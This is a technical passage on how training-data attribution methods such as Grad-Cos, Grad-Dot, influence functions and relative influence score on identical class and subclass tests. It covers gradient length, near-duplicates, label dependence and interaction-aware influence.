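| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | Grad-Dot | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Vehicle, logistic regression | Relative influence | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The small gap for Grad-Cos on CIFAR10 may be due to rounding. The published 0.99 could have been rounded from any value between 0.985 and 0.995, and the observed 0.92 lies between the tenth powers of those two values, 0.86 and 0.95.

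Last-layer cosine's top-10 success rate is four times what independence predicts, probably because inputs differ in difficulty. A typical photograph of a frog may have only frogs as neighbours, while an unusual one may lie near the border with another class. If $q$ is the chance that a ranked label agrees on a given input, the success rate on the first example, $p$, is the average of $q$, and the rate on the first ten is the average of $q^{10}$. The average of a tenth power is never below the tenth power of the average, so any spread in difficulty raises the top-10 rate above $p^{10}$.

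Suppose 32% of inputs are so easy that every label agrees, and on the other 68% each label agrees independently with probability 0.68. This mixture gives success rates of 0.78 on the first example and 0.33 on the first ten, matching the published rates. Other mixtures would fit them equally well.

The same reasoning applies to raw pixel distance on MNIST. When the nearest training image has the same class as the input, the next nine all do too in 68% of cases, compared with the 52% expected if matches were independent. Presumably a clearly written digit has many near matches of its own class, while an ambiguous one has neighbours from two classes.

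Relative influence shows the opposite pattern on the Vehicle data, and the difficulty of matching all ten labels can't explain it. If labels disagreed on 1% of inputs at every rank, as they do at the first, at most 10% of inputs would have a disagreement in the top ten, and the success rate would be at least 0.90. It is 0.61, so labels at the later ranks must disagree more often than at the first, on at least 4% of inputs on average. On AGNews with logistic regression, the same method's success rate falls from 0.97 to 0.48, whereas a 3% disagreement rate at every rank would leave it at 0.70 or higher.

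Both effects can occur together, so the first example is a poor guide to the other nine. On the CIFAR10 network, Grad-Dot scores 0.71 on the first example and 0.15 on the first ten. On the AGNews network, it scores 0.76 and 0.55. The ranking of two methods can also change. On the AGNews network, last-layer cosine scores higher than Grad-Dot on the first example (0.85 to 0.76) but lower on the first ten (0.51 to 0.55), though the second gap is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03.

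### Lists that barely depend on the input

The chance level of $C^{-k}$ assumes a fresh random list for every input. Some methods return nearly the same list each time, and they can score far above that level even when the list contains no useful information about the input.

On the Vehicle data, the dot product of raw inputs with the MLP has a success rate of 0.25 on the first example, exactly the chance level for four equal classes. On the first ten, its success rate is 0.15, while chance is about one in a million. The method doesn't seem to get any better between the first rank and the tenth. A dot product favours long vectors, so the same few long training vectors can come first for almost any test input. If the first ten are all buses, the method passes on every input that the model calls a bus, which is about a quarter of them, but a single van among the ten would make it fail on every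 input.

The standard deviation between repeats supports this reading. It is 0.12, about eight times what sampling 500 inputs would produce. If the fixed list had a single label in six of the ten repeats, with a success rate of 0.25 in each, and a mixture of labels in the other four, with a rate of zero, the mean would be 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.12. With logistic regression, the published figures are 0.27 on the first example and 0.16 on the first ten, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the same six-to-four split reproduces those too. The raw dot product doesn't use the model, so the two results should agree closely, as they do.

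A method that ignores its input can therefore score anything from zero to about $1/C$ on the top-k test, whatever the value of $k$, depending on the labels of the examples it favours. This makes $1/C$ the fairer baseline for a large $k$. On CIFAR10, Grad-Dot's score of 0.15 on the first ten is only modestly above this baseline of 0.1, though it is far above the one in ten billion expected from random selection.

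Influence functions have a related problem, since their lists for different test inputs draw on the small pool of images that Barshan and colleagues counted. When the shared examples come from several classes, the success rate falls to zero, the same score as a method that picks a different wrong example every time. Counting the distinct training examples across all the lists distinguishes the two methods. For 500 inputs with ten examples each, the count can range from 10, if every list is the same, to 5,000, if no example repeats.

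### A perfect score on a poor model

Logistic regression on CIFAR10 classifies only 35% of the test images correctly, but Grad-Cos and Grad-Dot both score 1.00 on this model, on the first example and on the first ten. This is possible because the test never uses the test image's true class. The distance between raw images scores 0.24 on the first example and 0.00 on the first ten.

For nearly two thirds of the inputs, Grad-Cos returns ten images that all have the same wrong label, so the user cannot tell from the labels that anything is wrong. Much of its success on the test comes from the gradients' dependence on the labels, as the next section explains.

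### Choosing and reporting $k$

The best $k$ depends first on how many examples the user will see. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) test selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25 documents, sizes they think a person can interpret.

The choice of $k$ also depends on which value separates the methods, and on easy data a larger $k$ does this better. On the MNIST network, cosine on the last hidden layer scores 0.99 and cosine on all hidden layers 0.98 on the first example, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 on the first ten. On the CIFAR10 network, a larger $k$ makes weak methods harder to tell apart. Cosine on raw images scores 0.29 and the influence function 0.10 on the first example, but both score 0.00 on the first ten.

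No single $k$ works well in both cases, so it makes sense to report the success rate at several values, such as 1, 5 and 10, along with the label share. For last-layer cosine on the CIFAR10 network, the published success rates are 0.78 at $k = 1$ and 0.33 at $k = 10$, so the label share at 10 could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.93. At the lower end, most failed lists would contain almost nothing from the predicted class after the first example, while at the upper end each failed list would contain only one image from another class.

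A score is hard to interpret without the number and sizes of the classes, which determine the chance level. Reports also need to state which label the retrieved examples are compared with. Hanawa and colleagues use the model's predicted label. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the test to language models and checks whether the top-retrieved examples share the test example's own label, which can be its task or source dataset. For a classifier, the choice of label can change the result only when the prediction is wrong.

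Standard deviations over repeated training runs are also worth reporting. On the Vehicle network, Grad-Dot's top-10 rate is 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a single run could easily have produced 0.4 or 0.7.

### Whether ten near-duplicates are ten pieces of evidence

Ten supporting examples give less reason for confidence if they are nearly identical photographs. Ten frames from one video of a cat would pass the top-10 test, and so would photographs of ten different cats.

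Duplicates in the training set also raise the top-10 score. If every photograph appeared ten times with the same label, the ten copies of one photograph would take the first ten places in any ranking, and the top-10 success rate would equal the rate on the first example. Last-layer cosine on the CIFAR10 network would stay at 0.78 instead of falling to 0.33, even though the method had not improved. Top-10 rates from two datasets are comparable only if the datasets contain similar amounts of repetition.

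Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, study what duplicates do to the model itself. The usual estimate of a group's influence adds up the influences of its members. Two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, although adding both to the training set does about as much as adding one. Heo and colleagues correct the sum with a term for each pair of examples. Let $u_i = H^{-1} g_i$ be the parameter shift associated with example $i$, $f$ the loss on the test input, and $H_f$ the matrix of its second derivatives. Adding a group $S$ to a training set of $N$ examples changes $f$ by about

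$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \langle \nabla f, u_i \rangle + \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i, j \in S} \kappa(i, j), \qquad \kappa(i, j) = u_i^{\top} H_f \, u_j .$$

The first sum is the ordinary influence estimate. When the examples shift the parameters in similar directions, the second sum is positive and reduces the benefit of adding the examples together.

For logistic regression with two classes, labeled 0 and 1, the pair term has a simple form. If $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $y$ is the label, then

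$$\kappa(a, b) = (p_a - y_a)(p_b - y_b) \, \langle x_a, x_b \rangle_M ,$$

where the last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, using a matrix $M$ built from the two Hessians. Take two similar inputs with label 1 and a predicted probability of 0.8. Each has a difference of −0.2, so the product is +0.04 and the pair is redundant. If the second example instead has label 0 and a predicted probability of 0.6, the product is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12, and the two examples together help more than the sum of their separate effects. Heo and colleagues show that the pattern also holds for deep classifiers with many classes.

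This is awkward for the top-k test because a method that retrieves close matches with the same label will tend to choose the pairs that overlap most. On three image datasets, Heo and colleagues averaged the pair term over every combination of classes. The averages were highest for pairs within one class and lowest for pairs from classes that look alike.

The effect reverses when examples are removed from the training set. Suppose one example has a first-order benefit of $b$ and a pair term with itself, or with an identical copy, of $b/10$, with the factors of $N$ absorbed into both. By the formula, adding ten copies lowers the loss by $10b - 5b = 5b$, half the first-order estimate. Removing ten copies raises it by $10b + 5b = 15b$, 50% more than the estimate. The copies substitute for one another, so removing one matters little while the rest remain, but removing all of them matters a lot.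 When an explanation shows ten copies, the prediction may depend on what they contain, but they all show the same thing.

Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. Their estimate had a higher rank correlation with the true effects than the plain sum did in every case, by up to 0.67.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, also object that taking the examples with the highest individual scores counts near-duplicates repeatedly. Their method replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. It first picks the example that most reduces the variance at the test input, then repeatedly picks the one that most reduces the remaining variance. This discounts a copy of an example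 already chosen, because the copy has less variance left to reduce.

How much less depends on how noisy the observations are. In the Gaussian process, suppose that every input has a prior variance of 1, that a training example has a covariance of $r$ with the test input, and that the noise in each observation has variance $\sigma^2$. Then $n$ exact copies of the example reduce the variance at the test input by

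$$\frac{n \, r^2}{n + \sigma^2} .$$

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Reduction from ten copies, relative to one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times |

Ten copies of a reliable observation provide barely more information than one. If the observations are very noisy and the noise is independent, each copy is a new measurement, and ten provide almost ten times as much information as one. The noise is not independent if someone labeled one photograph and the label was copied to the others, because any mistake was copied too. The ten labels then amount to one observation. Ten similar photographs of different cats, each labeled separately, can more reasonably be counted as ten pieces of evidence.

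Diverse sets are more useful for training. Tailor and colleagues chose 500 CIFAR10 training images to suit a sample of test images and trained a network on only those. It reached 35.3% accuracy with their selection, 30.8% with a random one and 23.2% with the images that an influence function ranked highest. Much of the influence function's shortfall came from choosing too many images from some classes, since requiring an equal number per class improved its accuracy substantially. This result is about training a model from scratch, and the best set for that may not be the best one to show a person.

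Schoenegger and Roth measure redundancy within an explanation more directly, by trying to rebuild the test input's loss gradient as a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients. Ten identical gradients rebuild it no better than one, so duplicates don't raise the score. The score is the ratio of the test gradient's squared length to the squared error, in decibels, and 0 dB is no better than guessing a zero vector. They applied this method to language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

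With ten documents ranked by word overlap with the test input, the score was 22.2 dB. Adding some variety, by choosing ten from the top 100 to balance rank against coverage of the other candidates, raised the score to 30.0 dB. Choosing for coverage alone gave a score of 15.5 dB.

Rankings from gradient-based methods did much worse. The ten most influential documents scored about −22 dB or lower, against −2.6 dB for random documents. This comparison calls for caution because the least influential documents scored best of all, at −0.14 dB. The weights have to add up to 1, so documents with large gradients can produce large errors, while documents with tiny gradients give a prediction close to zero, which avoids large errors. Low scores may therefore reflect large gradients as much as redundancy.

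Evaluators can report a simpler measure, diversity, alongside a top-k result. *AIDE* (2024), a method for choosing example-based explanations, defines the diversity of a set as 1 minus the average similarity between its members. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, ten copies of one photograph have a diversity of 0, two unrelated photographs with five copies each have a diversity of 0.56, and ten unrelated photographs have a diversity of 1. All three sets pass the top-10 test if the labels agree. High diversity is not good in itself, since a set of outliers would also have it. An evaluator who mainly wants to stop copies from inflating the score can keep one example from each cluster of near-duplicates and apply the test to the first ten that remain.

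## Why some attribution methods pass and others fail

Grad-Cos differs from Grad-Dot only in dividing by the lengths of the gradients. On the CIFAR10 network, this raises the success rate on the first ten examples from 0.15 to 0.92, so gradient length explains much of why the weaker methods fail. The success of Grad-Cos also depends on the labels, which are used to compute every loss gradient.

### How long gradients take over a ranking

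A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The test vector's length is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on the training vector's length and the cosine. The influence function and the Fisher kernel are also dot products, with vectors $H^{-1/2} g$ and $F^{-1/2} g$ respectively, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix.

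Hanawa and colleagues derive a condition under which an unsuitable example $j$ outranks a suitable example $i$:

$$\lVert \phi_i \rVert < \lVert \phi_j \rVert \cos(\phi_t, \phi_j).$$

The condition is sufficient because the cosine for $i$ can't exceed 1. If the vector for $j$ is 50 times as long as the one for $i$, $j$ scores higher whenever its cosine is above 0.02, even if the vector for $i$ points in exactly the same direction as the test vector.

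In a comparison of vector lengths on the CIFAR10 network, very long vectors were rare among the training images, but all the images that the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot ranked first had them. The same images ranked first for many test images, regardless of the test images' class. On the news data, the influence function selected a headline about the death of a Greek judoka, labeled "Sports", as the supporting example for a headline about John Kerry's lead in California.

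A classifier's gradient on an example is large mainly when the model fits that example badly. Koh and Liang show this for logistic regression with two classes, where the influence of a training example contains the factor $1 - p_i$. Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's own label. The factor is 0.01 for an example with $p_i = 0.99$, and 0.95 for a mislabelled example with $p_i = 0.05$.

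Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe the reverse effect, a "low-loss penalty" that leads influence estimators to assign little influence to examples the model predicts confidently. They trained a classifier to separate frogs from a mixed class of airplanes and handwritten zeros, with 10,000 ordinary training images and 150 added ones. The handwritten digits in the training set should matter most for a test image of a digit, but existing estimators consistently failed to rank them highly. Hammoudeh and Lowd then rescaled each gradient to length 1, which improved the precision of the rankings by a factor of up to 25.

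If badly fitted examples cause the problem, it should be worse for accurate models, where a few such examples stand out against many with tiny gradients. Hanawa and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Grad-Dot's success rate on the first example averages 0.91 over the seven models with an accuracy of 81% or less, and 0.46 over the six with 86% or more, though the comparison is rough because the models also differ in dataset and type. The same explanation helps account for Grad-Dot's perfect score on the inaccurate logistic regression for CIFAR10, because when a model fits most examples badly, no small group of them has exceptionally large gradients.

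The same property helps find mistakes in the training data. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes methods that deliberately look for this property, on the grounds that mislabelled examples have unusually large gradients that point away from those of normal examples.

### Relative influence and class outliers

Barshan and colleagues derive relative influence by asking which training example can change the test loss most if the total disturbance to the model is limited. Let $I_{t,i}$ be the influence of example $i$ on the test input and $I_{i,i}$ its influence on its own loss. Changing the example's weight by $\epsilon$ changes the test loss by about $\epsilon I_{t,i}$ in size, and the expected squared change in the model's losses is $\epsilon^2 I_{i,i}$. Capping this disturbance at $\delta^2$ limits $\epsilon$ to $\delta / \sqrt{I_{i,i}}$, so the best example is the one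 with the largest

$$\frac{|I_{t,i}|}{\sqrt{I_{i,i}}} .$$

An outlier uses up the permitted disturbance with a very small change in weight.

Barshan and colleagues checked this by retraining a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top-ranked training example and measured what changed.

| Method that chose the removed example | Change in test loss | Change in parameters | Combined change in training losses |
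|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The two influence methods had similar effects on the test image, given standard errors between 0.002 and 0.003. But removing the influence function's choice had side effects about ten times as large as removing relative influence's choice, so relative influence found examples more specific to that prediction.

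A training example that the model fits badly can still have the same label as the test example. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to classify surnames by language and asked why it labeled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six most influential training names, including "Tokovoi", "Nasikan" and "Bakai", were all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsayukov", which are much better explanations. Both lists pass the top-6 test because every name on them is labeled "Russian". Long gradients cause failures only when the top-ranked outliers come from other classes.

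*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) studies training examples that have a high loss and partly resemble another class. It compares four attribution methods on a classifier of dogs and fish. The images that appeared in the most explanations usually had a high loss, and the most frequent were hard even for a person to classify. With five examples per explanation, the influence function used only 5.9% of the training set, compared with 22% for relative influence. The average similarity between the test image and its explanation was 0.52 for the influence function and 0.76 for relative influence.

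One of the four methods, called datamodels, doesn't use gradients. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. It drew on only 10% of the training set and also favoured high-loss images. This suggests that some outliers affect many predictions, and that their apparent influence isn't just an artefact of multiplying gradients.

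Suppressing outliers can exclude useful examples, because an outlier can be the right example to show for an input that is ambiguous in the same way. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a dataset of text messages, for example by labeling all French messages as spam. They then measured the share of messages in each explanation to which the rule applied, whether or not their labels obeyed it. With five examples per explanation, the share was 80% for the influence function and 30% for relative influence. The relevant messages had high losses because the rule made their labels ambiguous, so relative influence ranked them low.

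### What the repairs achieve

Hanawa and colleagues tried to repair the failing methods by replacing the dot product with a distance or a cosine between the same vectors. Neither favours very long vectors. These are the success rates on the CIFAR10 network:

| Vectors compared | Examples tested | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradients | first | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
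| Loss gradients | first ten | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Fisher kernel vectors | first | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fisher kernel vectors | first ten | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Influence function vectors | first | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Influence function vectors | first ten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Grad-Cos is the cosine of loss gradients, and relative influence is the cosine of influence function vectors. On the first example, using the cosine raises the Fisher kernel's score from 0.20 to 0.93 but leaves the influence function's at 0.12, barely above the chance level of 0.1, so vector length can't be the influence function's only problem there. On the AGNews network, using the cosine raises the influence function's score from 0.24 to 1.00, so the remaining problem doesn't affect every network.

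Koh and Liang's work suggests that influence functions may fail the test because of the inverse Hessian. For two classes, the influence function contains the product $x_t^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian this product can't be negative. The inverse Hessian stretches directions in which the training inputs vary little, which allows the product to have either sign. As a result, an image with the predicted label may get a negative score, and one with a different label a positive score. Dividing by the lengths never changes the sign, so it can't correct this.

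This account doesn't explain why the cosine works so well for the Fisher kernel. In logistic regression, the Hessian and the Fisher information matrix are the same because the second derivatives of the loss don't depend on the label. The influence function and the Fisher kernel should therefore produce identical rankings, but their published results differ. On CIFAR10 with logistic regression, the cosine versions have success rates of 0.13 for the influence function and 0.99 for the Fisher kernel. On the TREC questions, the original versions have rates of 0.86 and 0.24. These gaps must come from how Hanawa and colleagues computed or inverted the matrices. Barshan and colleagues found that using either matrix returned similar examples in practice. The score of 0.12 is thus weak evidence against relative influence as a method.

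Damping may be the difference. Researchers often add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that they can invert it safely. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show what happens when $\lambda$ is much larger than the Hessian:

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I .$$

The curvature then drops out, and relative influence gives nearly the same ranking as Grad-Cos. The success rate of relative influence can therefore depend heavily on a setting that users may not notice. Bacha and George prefer to leave the curvature out for large networks, where the Hessian is often nearly impossible to invert accurately. In the one comparison they show, Grad-Cos returned images that looked like the test image, while the influence function often returned outliers. A single comparison isn't enough to tell how common this problem is.

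The same examples can come up repeatedly for reasons other than long gradients. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four models that generate music. They scored 30,000 training segments against 480 outputs from each model and measured the share of variation in scores that was common to all outputs. For the smallest model, this share was 0.106 with both Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos. For another, it was 0.403 with Grad-Dot and 0.401 with Grad-Cos. The share expected by chance is about 0.002.

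The segments that scored highly for every output didn't have especially long gradients. The rank correlation between a segment's average Grad-Dot score and its gradient length was between −0.06 and 0.15. The outputs' gradients shared a common direction, and segments aligned with it scored highly for all of them. Using the cosine can't remove this shared direction. These models have no classes, so the result isn't direct evidence about label agreement, but it does limit how far the explanation from classifiers extends. *Influcoder* (2026) still uses the cosine for language models to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients.

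### Why Grad-Cos finds the right labels

Removing the effect of length explains why Grad-Cos avoids one kind of failure, but not why its top examples have the right label so reliably. Hanawa and colleagues explain this with softmax regression, which is logistic regression for any number of classes. The model has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and turns the products $\langle w_c, x \rangle$ into probabilities. Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ the vector with 1 at the label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The residual is $r = p - e_y$, and the gradient of the loss for the weights of class $c$ is

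$$\nabla_{w_c} \ell = r_c \, x .$$

Multiplying the gradients of two examples and adding over the classes gives

$$\langle g, g' \rangle = \sum_c r_c r'_c \langle x, x' \rangle = \langle r, r' \rangle \langle x, x' \rangle .$$

The lengths factor in the same way, so the Grad-Cos score is

$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r') \cos(x, x') .$$

The first factor compares the model's errors, or residuals, and the second compares the inputs. The first depends strongly on the labels because a residual is negative for the labeled class and positive or zero for every other class. Hanawa and colleagues conclude that the cosine between two residuals is never negative when the examples share a label, but can be negative when they don't.

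A sharper bound is available. Let $a = 1 - p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to all classes other than the label, and let $q$ describe how it divides that probability among them. Then

$$r = a \, (q - e_y),$$

where the entries of $q$ add up to 1 and $q_y = 0$. The factor $a$ measures how badly the model fits the example and cancels in the cosine. For two examples with the same label,

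$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{1 + \langle q, q' \rangle}{\sqrt{(1 + \lVert q \rVert^2)(1 + \lVert q' \rVert^2)}} \ge \frac{1}{2},$$

because the numerator is at least 1 and neither squared length in the denominator exceeds 1. For different labels $y$ and $y'$, the numerator becomes $\langle q, q' \rangle - q_{y'} - q'_y$, which is at most $\lVert q \rVert \lVert q' \rVert$. Therefore

$$\cos(r, r') \le \frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert q \rVert^2}} \cdot \frac{\lVert q' \rVert}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert q' \rVert^2}} \le \frac{1}{2} .$$

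A cosine of $\frac{1}{2}$ is the worst case for both same-label and different-label pairs. Two examples with the same label reach it only if the model confuses them with two different classes, each with complete certainty. Two examples with different labels reach it only if the model confuses both with the same third class. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the residual cosine is 1 for the same label and about −0.11 for different labels. With two classes, all of $q$'s probability is on the one wrong class, so the cosine is 1 for the same label and −1 for different labels.

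When no two inputs have a negative cosine, as with raw pixel values and word counts, Grad-Cos gives an example with the predicted label a score of at least half its input cosine, and an example with another label a score of at most half its input cosine. An example with another label can therefore outrank one with the predicted label only if its input is more similar to the test input. So Grad-Cos passes the top-k test whenever the cosine of raw inputs does, apart from ties. It also passes in many cases where the raw cosine fails. On CIFAR10 with logistic regression, the success rate on the first example is 0.26 for the raw cosine and 1.00 for Grad-Cos.

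With two classes and positive input cosines, every example with the predicted label ranks above every example with the other label, so Grad-Cos passes for any $k$ up to the size of the predicted class. This holds for any weights, even those of an untrained model. This ranking by label also explains the earlier result in which every training 7 seemed helpful and every 1 harmful when Koh and Liang left out the Hessian.

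The guarantee no longer holds if the cosine between two inputs can be negative, for example after centring each feature on zero. A training example with a different label can then get a positive score if its input has a negative cosine with the test input.

It also weakens in deep networks. The gradient for the last layer has the same form, with the last hidden layer in place of the input. For an earlier layer $\ell$ with input $h_\ell$, let $\delta_\ell$ be the error signal that reaches the layer's output. If each weight appears only once in the network, the layer contributes

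$$\langle \delta_\ell, \delta'_\ell \rangle \langle h_\ell, h'_\ell \rangle$$

to the dot product of the gradients. The error signal is the residual after passing backwards through the later layers, and the effect of those layers depends on the input. Two examples with the same label can therefore have error signals that point in opposite directions. Convolutional layers complicate matters further because they use the same weights at many positions, so their gradients are sums of such products.

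Hanawa and colleagues tested the idea on the CIFAR10 network by pairing each test image with one random training image of the same class and one of a different class. They conclude from the score distributions that the residual cosine is essential in deep networks too. However, Grad-Cos still scores lower on deep networks in their results. On the first ten examples, it averages 0.99 over the six logistic regressions and 0.93 over the seven networks.

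### When an outlier outranks a good example

An example with three classes shows how Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos can disagree. The model gives a test input the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), so it predicts class 1. One training example is well fitted, with label 1 and probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The other is an outlier with label 2, but the model gives it the probabilities (0.02, 0.03, 0.95), predicting class 3. Both training inputs have the same length and the same dot product with the test input, so their scores differ only because of their residuals.

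| Example | Residual | Length | Dot product with test residual | Cosine with test residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test input, predicted class 1 | (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.37 | | |
| Well-fitted example, class 1 | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| Outlier, class 2 | (0.02, −0.97, 0.95) | 1.36 | 0.087 | 0.17 |

Grad-Cos ranks the well-fitted example first and passes the identical class test. Grad-Dot fails because it ranks the outlier first. The outlier's cosine is almost six times smaller than the well-fitted example's, but its residual is 55 times as long.

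Grad-Dot is nevertheless right about the effect of a training step. If the dot product of the inputs is 1, a step of size $\eta$ on a training example with residual $r$ changes the test input's class scores, the values that the model converts into probabilities, by $-\eta r$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the results are:

| Training step on | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
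| No step | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | |
| Well-fitted example | 0.701 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.0009 |
| Outlier | 0.705 | 0.111 | 0.184 | 0.0074 |

The step on the outlier lowers the test loss about eight times as much, even though it also makes class 2 more likely. It lowers the loss because it makes class 3, the most likely alternative to the predicted class, less likely. The outlier therefore does support the prediction, though unintuitively, which matters for whether the test measures faithfulness at all.

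In softmax regression with non-negative inputs, this can happen only with at least three classes. With two, training on an example with the other label never makes the prediction more likely, so the example's Grad-Dot score can't be positive. All the datasets in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments have at least four classes.

### Unequal access to the labels

Every gradient-based score uses the training example's recorded label and the label the model predicted for the test input. The identical class test checks whether these two labels match, so a score equal to 1 when they match and 0 otherwise would have a perfect success rate without using the inputs. The residual cosine is close to such a score.

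Hidden-layer similarity uses only the inputs, not the labels, so it can identify examples of the right class only if the network's representations are grouped by class. On MobileNetV2, they are grouped well enough that the top-ranked example always has the right class. On the smaller CIFAR10 network, which is 72% accurate, last-layer cosine scores 0.78 and Grad-Cos scores 0.99. Grad-Cos also uses the labels, so this gap doesn't show that gradients capture similarity better.

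An evaluator could make the comparison more even by using labels in the hidden-layer methods, for example by searching only among training examples with the predicted label. Those methods would then always pass if the class has at least $k$ examples, so the test could no longer separate them from Grad-Cos. A less drastic option is to multiply the last-layer cosine by the residual cosine, which gives Grad-Cos restricted to the last layer's weights.

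The other way is to remove the labels from the gradients. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* defines similarity with gradients of the network's output instead of its loss, so it needs no labels. The paper proves that, for common networks with a single output, two inputs with the same output gradient also have the same output. Hanawa and colleagues tested only the version with loss gradients, so their results don't show how well the cosine would do without labels.

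Normalizing the gradients doesn't always preserve the label. If a regression model has a single output and a squared loss, the residual is one number, and dividing the gradient by its length leaves only the residual's sign. Tailor and colleagues note that relative influence doesn't depend on the labels in the setting they study. In classification, the residual is a vector, and its direction still depends on the label after normalization.

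Comparisons among gradient-based scores are fairer because all of them use the labels. The poor results of the influence function and the Fisher kernel are therefore more damaging, since they often returned examples of the wrong class even though their formulas contained both labels. Grad-Cos's lead over hidden-layer similarity is much less informative. Bacha and George chose Grad-Cos partly because it did best on Hanawa and colleagues' tests, but its result on the identical class test adds little to the case for choosing it.

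## Why sharing a class is not enough to be relevant

Suppose an attribution method ignores the photograph and returns one stored example per class, the same cat for every "cat" prediction and the same dog for every "dog" prediction. It passes the identical class test on every input, and with ten stored examples per class it also passes the top-10 test. But the user learns nothing from its explanations beyond the prediction itself.

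The representer point method, introduced in 2018, comes close to this. It retrains a network's last layer with a penalty on large weights, so that the model's output can be written as a sum of contributions from the training examples. On a classifier of cars and horses, it ranked the same training image first for four different photographs of cars. Changing the strength of the penalty sometimes changed which image came first, but it was still the same image for all four photographs.

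The formula explains how this can happen. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, a toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, give the contribution of training example $i$ as

$$-\frac{\partial \ell(z_i)}{\partial f_i} \, \langle h_i, h_t \rangle ,$$

where $f_i$ is the model's output for the example, and $h_i$ and $h_t$ are the last-layer activations of the training example and the test input. The first factor doesn't depend on the test input. A training example with a large first factor and a long activation vector can therefore rank first for every input that the model puts in the same class.

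### The identical subclass test

Hanawa and colleagues designed a second test that a method can't pass just by matching labels. They assign each class of a dataset at random to one of two groups and train the model to predict only the group. The original classes become hidden subclasses. If one group contains cats, frogs and trucks, all of those images have the same label, but the attribution method still has to find a training image of a cat when given a test image of a cat.

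Let $s(z)$ be the subclass of an example. The identical subclass test requires

$$\arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{D}} R(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \bar{z} \implies s(\bar{z}) = s(z_{\text{test}}),$$

and the top-k version requires $s(\bar{z}^{\,j}) = s(z_{\text{test}})$ for every $j$ from 1 to $k$. Both apply only to inputs that the model assigns to the correct group. If the model puts a cat in the other group, the examples that support its prediction come from a group with no cats in it.

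Hanawa and colleagues again justify the test by plausibility. They consider it nonsensical to say that a cat is an animal because a similar frog is an animal. They accept that some users would find the frog a reasonable example, since both animals have eyes, but argue that not every user will have the same taxonomy in mind. They group the classes at random so that no particular taxonomy can favour one method over another.

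Random groups also make the test easier to justify than natural groups do, because cats and trucks have little in common that could make one good evidence for the other. The toolkit by Bareeva and colleagues allows both kinds of group, and its demonstration merges all the cat classes of an image dataset into one class and all the dog classes into another. One breed of cat may be fair evidence that another is a cat, so failing the test there counts less against an attribution method.

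A method that knows only the group passes on one input in five when ten equally common classes form two groups of five. The split doesn't matter. If one group has $m$ of the $C$ classes, a fraction $m/C$ of the inputs belong to it, and each passes with probability $1/m$. Each group therefore adds $1/C$ to the success rate, for a total of

$$\frac{m}{C} \cdot \frac{1}{m} + \frac{C-m}{C} \cdot \frac{1}{C-m} = \frac{2}{C} .$$

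If the method picks members of the group at random, the rate for the first ten examples falls to about $0.2^{10}$, or one in ten million. If the method always returns the same ten frogs for one group and the same ten ships for the other, the rate stays at 0.2.

### What the subclass results show

Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on the same 13 dataset-model pairs, retraining each model on two groups. The table compares Grad-Cos with the group-only baseline, which assumes classes of equal size, and with the cosine of raw inputs, which doesn't use the model.

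| Dataset and model | Group only, first example | Raw cosine, first example | Grad-Cos, first example | Grad-Cos, first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR10, MobileNetV2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR10, CNN | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR10, logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
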